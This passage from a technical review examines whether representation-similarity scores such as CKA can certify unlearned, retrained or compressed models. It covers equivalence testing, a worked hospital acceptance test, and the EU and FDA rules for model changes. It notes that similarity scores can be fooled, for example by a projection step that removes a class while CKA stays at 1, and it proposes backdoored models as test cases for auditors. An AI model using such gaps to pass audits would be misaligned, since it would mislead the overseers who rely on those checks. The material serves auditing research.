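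On CIFAR-100, the original model gets a higher combined score than POUR-D, even though it has forgotten nothing. DELETE's low scores partly reflect real damage to the retained classes. But on CIFAR-10, DELETE and the original model have the same CKA on the forgotten class, although DELETE recognises 2.4% of those images and the original recognises 95%.

Centring may explain this. When every image comes from one class, centring removes the class's average position, which largely determines the label. CKA then compares only how the images are arranged within the class. A model could move every aeroplane into the region for ships without changing that arrangement.

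The forgotten class also has a much higher CKA on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, for both the original and unlearned models. Le and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-100's classes being harder to separate. But CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, and ordinary CKA rises with fewer inputs, so part of the difference could be bias.

The results also cast doubt on the claim that retrained models differ mainly by rotation and scale. If they did, the original and retrained models should have a CKA close to 1 on the classes both learned. On CIFAR-100, the CKA was 0.78, although the two models had similar accuracy on those classes and the retrained model had learned all but one of the 100 classes.

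A second version of the method, POUR-P, separates the score from behaviour completely. It leaves the encoder as it was and inserts one step before the final classifier. If w is the classifier's weight vector for the forgotten class and z is an image's activation vector, the step replaces z with

z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w.

This removes the component of z along w, so the forgotten class always scores zero before any constant term is added. Accuracy on that class fell to 0% on both datasets, but CKA between the old and new encoders is necessarily 1.

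Comparing activations after the step would hardly help when there are many classes. In the idealised geometry that Le and colleagues assume, C classes occupy C − 1 directions of equal variance, and the step deletes one of them. If the variation within each class is negligible, linear CKA between the activations before and after is

√[(C − 2) / (C − 1)],

or 0.94 for 10 classes and 0.995 for 100. The model has lost an entire class, but CKA across all the classes barely registers it.

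### Other evidence from unlearned models

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that CKA with the retrained model is a poor sign of successful unlearning. Unlearned models were not necessarily closer to the retrained model than the original was. Early layers were highly similar for every pair of models, and most differences appeared in later layers.

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) uses CKA to compare text-and-image models before and after unlearning, which was meant to stop them from complying with harmful requests. In five of six cases, unlearning on one kind of input carried over more strongly to the other kind when CKA on that other kind was lower. The exception was LLaVA, where training on harmful text alone cut the success rate of attacks through images from 86% to 1%, while CKA on harmful images was still 0.95. CKA could stay that high if training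 shifted the representations of all the harmful images in a similar way, because it was computed on those images separately.

Some researchers have started to measure how much retrained models differ from each other. *AI Engram* (2026) uses CKA between models retrained with different seeds as a realistic upper limit, because even these models score below 1. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) resamples ten retrained models 10,000 times to estimate the normal range of differences between pairs, then checks whether an unlearned model falls outside it. This range is a much better baseline than a perfect score, but falling within it doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the data.

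Trying to recover the information is a more direct test. Le and colleagues trained a simple attack to tell from an image's activations whether the model was trained on that image. On the forgotten CIFAR-100 class, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against the original model and 46% against POUR-D, although the original had the higher combined CKA score. The success rate was also 62% against POUR-P, which had stopped recognising the class but kept its encoder.

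## What would an acceptance test based on similarity need?

Scores from retrained models show which values are normal, but an acceptance test has to turn one score into a decision with known error rates. The user needs a stated tolerance, a procedure fixed in advance, and two groups of model variants, one already known to behave acceptably and one known not to.

### Stating the behaviour and the tolerance

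The tolerance should limit differences in behaviour, because a user does not directly care whether CKA is 0.91 or 0.95. For example, a hospital might allow a new model to disagree with the approved one on at most 5% of its scans.

For numerical outputs, Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, require the outputs f(x) and f′(x) of the original and compressed models to satisfy

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for at least a share γ of inputs.

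They argue that requiring a copy to stay within ε on every input is often too strict. A copy that exceeded ε on 0.5% of inputs and one that exceeded it on 10% would both fail, so the result would not show which was better.

Their method proves such statements for small networks, but it can reject good copies. In their one-dimensional example, the proof guarantees that at least 23.6% of inputs stay within ε, while a direct calculation from the same limits on the difference gives 78%. They also measure γ as a share of the space of possible inputs, but a user usually cares more about the share of inputs that customers actually send.

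### Fixing the procedure beforehand

The auditor should choose the layer, the comparison inputs, the measure and the method of preparing the activations before seeing any of the candidate's scores, but can experiment freely on other models first. Suppose a misbehaving candidate has a 5% chance of passing under any one combination of choices. If the auditor tries ten combinations and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Scores from the same two models are usually related, so the real figure would be lower, but probably still well above 5%.

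The rules for scoring outputs also affect the result. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text. Measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same text.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally accurate, and with little data it rarely gives evidence against this. Suppose a compressed copy answers 100 questions, gets 6 wrong that the original got right, and gets 2 right that the original got wrong. The usual test for paired answers gives a p-value of 0.29, so the difference is not significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 8.6 percentage points to a gain of 0.6.

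An equivalence test assumes that the true difference Δ is at least as large as a margin m, set by the user, in one direction or the other, unless the data show otherwise. The standard version, two one-sided tests (TOST), certifies a copy only if it rejects both Δ ≤ −m and Δ ≥ m, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −m and m. Since Δ cannot be beyond both limits at once, the chance of wrongly certifying a copy is at most about 5%. Too little data now leads to a failure instead of a pass. With a margin of two points, the copy in the example fails.

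Singh works out how many questions such a test needs. Each question contributes +1 if the copy repairs a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 otherwise. If the true difference in accuracy is zero, the variance of these values is the share of flips, p. The formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m²,

where 1.645 sets the 5% error rate and 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of certifying two equally accurate models. The difficulty of the questions doesn't enter the formula, except through its effect on flips.

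The formula seems to give too few questions. When the true difference is zero, each one-sided test succeeds 80% of the time, but both succeed together only 60% of the time (2 × 0.80 − 1). Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the joint success rate to 80% and the number of questions by 39%. The table uses a margin of two points and the median share of flips that Singh found in public records of compressed models.

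| Benchmark | Flips | Questions by Singh's formula | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

Certifying two models would require four times as many questions if the margin were halved to one point, or if the models had four times as many flips.

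Published claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 such claims from papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None came with a numerical margin declared in advance or with the individual answers for the tasks it relied on. Singh considers the claims unproven by the evidence reported, but does not call any of them false.

Passing an equivalence test on accuracy shows only that two models have equal accuracy, within the chosen margin. Singh compared two 4-bit copies of one model, made by different methods, on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems, one copy was right and the other was wrong. With enough problems, the test could show that their accuracies are within two points of each other. A user who needs the same answers should instead set the margin on the disagreement rate.

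The margin should be based on how much difference the user can tolerate. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses TOST to compare two kinds of probe across ten models, with a margin of 0.03, twice the tolerance of 0.015 observed in its own data. Basing the margin on observed data may be reasonable when nobody depends on the result. In an acceptance test, though, a margin based on how much models usually vary would allow large differences whenever they are common.

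### Models with known answers

Setting a threshold so that 95% of acceptable variants pass controls only false rejection, which is also the weakness of an ordinary significance test. A measure that returned random numbers would meet this requirement and also pass 95% of misbehaving variants. The auditor therefore needs both acceptable and misbehaving variants.

The acceptable variants should differ from the reference in the way the candidate is supposed to. For a retrained model, they should be copies retrained with different random seeds. For a compressed copy, they could be compressed versions the user has already approved. The auditor must also check the variants' outputs, since separately trained models can disagree often. If retrained copies disagree with the reference on 8% of scans and the tolerance is 5%, they are not acceptable variants, even if their similarity scores look normal.

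Ding and colleagues describe a counter-audit, in which people collect models that are known to behave differently in order to test the tool that auditors use. They also suggest using models with backdoors, which are built to misclassify certain inputs, as test cases. The groups of models that Klabunde and colleagues trained on random labels or artificial clues could also serve as misbehaving variants.

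The hardest variants to detect are the most informative. Passing a network trained on random labels would be a serious failure, but rejecting one is easy, and is little evidence that the test would reject a candidate that disagrees with the reference on 6% of scans when the limit is 5%. Linear CKA detected artificial clues in image models much better than it tracked ordinary differences in outputs, so an auditor who tested it only on such clues would trust it far too much.

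Some misbehaviour may not affect the scores. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* describes an experiment on handwritten digits that changed how the units in a network were organised. The change had no statistically significant effect on RSA, CKA or Procrustes scores, but the two groups of networks differed significantly in how well they handled unfamiliar inputs. An auditor would discover this problem only by including such networks among the misbehaving variants.

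### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A hospital has approved a model that reads scans, and its supplier wants to replace it with a retrained one. The hospital allows disagreement on up to 5% of scans. It fixes the measure (linear CKA), the layer and a set of 5,000 scans. The supplier then trains 20 copies that differ only in random seed, and the hospital confirms that their disagreement is within the limit.

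Twenty copies form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If the 5th percentile of their CKA scores is 0.91, a threshold of 0.91 should reject about 5% of comparable pairs.

But the 190 scores are not independent, because each copy appears in 19 of them. One unusual copy could therefore produce the lowest 10% of scores and determine the threshold by itself. Ding and colleagues also warn that p-values based on independence would be invalid for models with shared sources of randomness. The 5% figure also assumes that the approved model is a typical member of the group. If it is unusual, most acceptable replacements could score below 0.91 against it.

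Comparing each copy with the approved model avoids both problems. This gives only 20 scores, and the hospital could use the lowest as its threshold. If the new model comes from the same training procedure, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21 scores, so the chance that it falls below the other 20 is 1/21, or 4.8%. That is an average over many sets of 20 copies. For the hospital's particular threshold, the 95% upper bound on the false rejection rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

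The hospital also needs an estimate of false acceptance. Suppose the supplier trains 60 independent variants that exceed the 5% limit, and none reaches the threshold. If the test really accepted a share p of such variants, the chance of seeing no acceptance in 60 would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, which is the 95% upper bound. If some variants do pass, the bound rises quickly:

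| Misbehaving variants that pass, out of 60 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

The bound applies only to variants of the same kinds in the same mixture. If the 60 variants include ten of each of six kinds, the bound for any one kind is about 26%. If the hospital raises the threshold until none of the 60 passes, the bound no longer holds, and the hospital needs new variants to estimate the error rate.

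The hospital should report both rates with their bounds and the kinds of variants it used. A rejected model could go through the full approval tests, so a false rejection would add time and expense without necessarily wasting the model. If many misbehaving variants score as high as the acceptable ones, no threshold will separate the two groups, and the hospital needs a different measure or test.

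### The same rule for outputs

The calculation for 60 variants also works for individual inputs. If a candidate fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of no failures in n independent random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

If there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n, because log(1 − p) is about −p for small p. The bound is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000.

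A test that allows no disagreements can reject good candidates. If the user allows a disagreement rate of 1% and a candidate's true rate is 0.5%, the candidate has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 inputs without a disagreement. With 2,000 inputs and a limit of 12 disagreements, it would pass about 79% of the time, while a candidate with a true rate of 1% would pass about 4% of the time.

The 3/n bound applies to this particular candidate on inputs from a stated source. The bound from 60 misbehaving variants applies to the similarity test's error rate on other models, and is relevant to the candidate only if the candidate resembles them. The hospital could learn more about ordinary scans by running both models on 3,000 of them than by training 80 extra networks. Almost no one could train 80 variants of a large language model from scratch. The similarity test is worth running only if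 it detects problems that the output test misses.

### Which tests are worth combining?

Braun and colleagues show that representations and functions can vary separately, so a test of a model's internals and a test of its outputs can give different results. But the difference is useful only if it reveals misbehaviour.

Suppose an output test misses 10 of 60 misbehaving variants and a similarity test misses 12. If the misses are independent, about two variants should pass both tests. If the similarity test misses the same ten as the output test, it catches none of the variants that the output test missed. The auditor should therefore measure the similarity test's false acceptance rate on variants that have already passed the output test. Requiring a candidate to pass both tests can also increase false rejections. If each test rejects 5% of acceptable candidates, together they reject between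 5% and 10%.

The similarity test is most useful when the available inputs do not reveal how the candidate's outputs differ from the reference model's. Suppose a candidate relies on an artificial clue that is present in every ordinary image. If the auditor has images in which the clue is misleading, comparing the models' answers on them is simpler than comparing activations. Otherwise, the auditor has to hope that activations on ordinary images reveal the reliance on the clue. Ding and colleagues' results for sentences with misleading word overlap show that this can work to some extent, but the digit experiment shows that it can fail.

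A test based on CKA would probably gain less from adding RSA or Procrustes distance than from adding a different kind of test, because all three similarity measures summarise the same activations and ignore many of the same changes. Grant's method of swapping activity between models differs more from CKA, because it tests what effect the activations have.

A test could also compare outputs on inputs beyond the available data. Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, measure how often two classifiers agree, first on real data and then on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of each variable. They call these measures distributional and geometric alignment. In one constructed case, two classifiers were each 94% accurate, so they agreed on at least 88% of the test data, but they agreed on only 45% of the input space.

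Santos and colleagues compared heavily pruned decision trees with unpruned ones on 92 datasets. Agreement on real data and agreement across the input space had a correlation of 0.745, but several pairs of trees agreed on more than 80% of real data and less than 30% of the input space. The pruned and unpruned trees were probably much less alike than a model and its altered copy usually are. The pruning rule picks the setting that cuts a tree back to its root, so many pruned trees may have given every input the same answer.

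Geometric alignment can show that agreement depends on where the data lie, which matters if the inputs are likely to change, but it cannot replace a test on real inputs. Only models that agree everywhere are certain to agree on any given part of the space, whereas Santos and colleagues suggest that agreement across the whole space is enough. If real data occupy 1% of the space, two models can agree on the other 99% and disagree on every real case. Images made of uniformly random pixels would almost always look like static, so agreement on them would be weak evidence of how the models handle photographs of a rare disease or a night-time scene. Santos and colleagues tested only tabular data and did not compare activations, so their results don't show whether geometric alignment would find more problems than an internal score.

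### What regulators ask for when a model changes

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes a procedure that resembles acceptance by comparison. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Under it, developers run lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life and a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

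An appendix to the chapter, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model with regard to a particular risk. The new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- On relevant benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
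- The developer knows of no differences in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think that it has increased.

The developer must also add a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference. The appendix gives no number for this margin. A model that qualifies does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk.

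These conditions concern whether the new model is more dangerous, not whether it gives the same answers. A model that had become worse at designing weapons would satisfy the benchmark condition even if its other behaviour had changed completely. Similarity of activations is not among the conditions. The appendix says evaluators should have access to activations where appropriate, which would let them calculate a similarity score, but it does not specify how much weight that score should have.

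A reference model must generally have gone through the full risk assessment itself or have been on the market before the code was published. This seems to prevent a developer from approving a long series of models by comparing each only with the one before, which could let small differences add up unnoticed. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped for the new model.

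The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI agree on future changes with it in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews this plan with the device's marketing application. The manufacturer can then make the changes without a new application for each one.

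The FDA's summary of the guidance doesn't mention similarity scores or name a particular validation test. A maker who wanted to use a similarity score would have to justify it as part of the validation method. The maker could support that case by calibrating the score on acceptable and misbehaving variants of the model, and would have to set the threshold before retraining.
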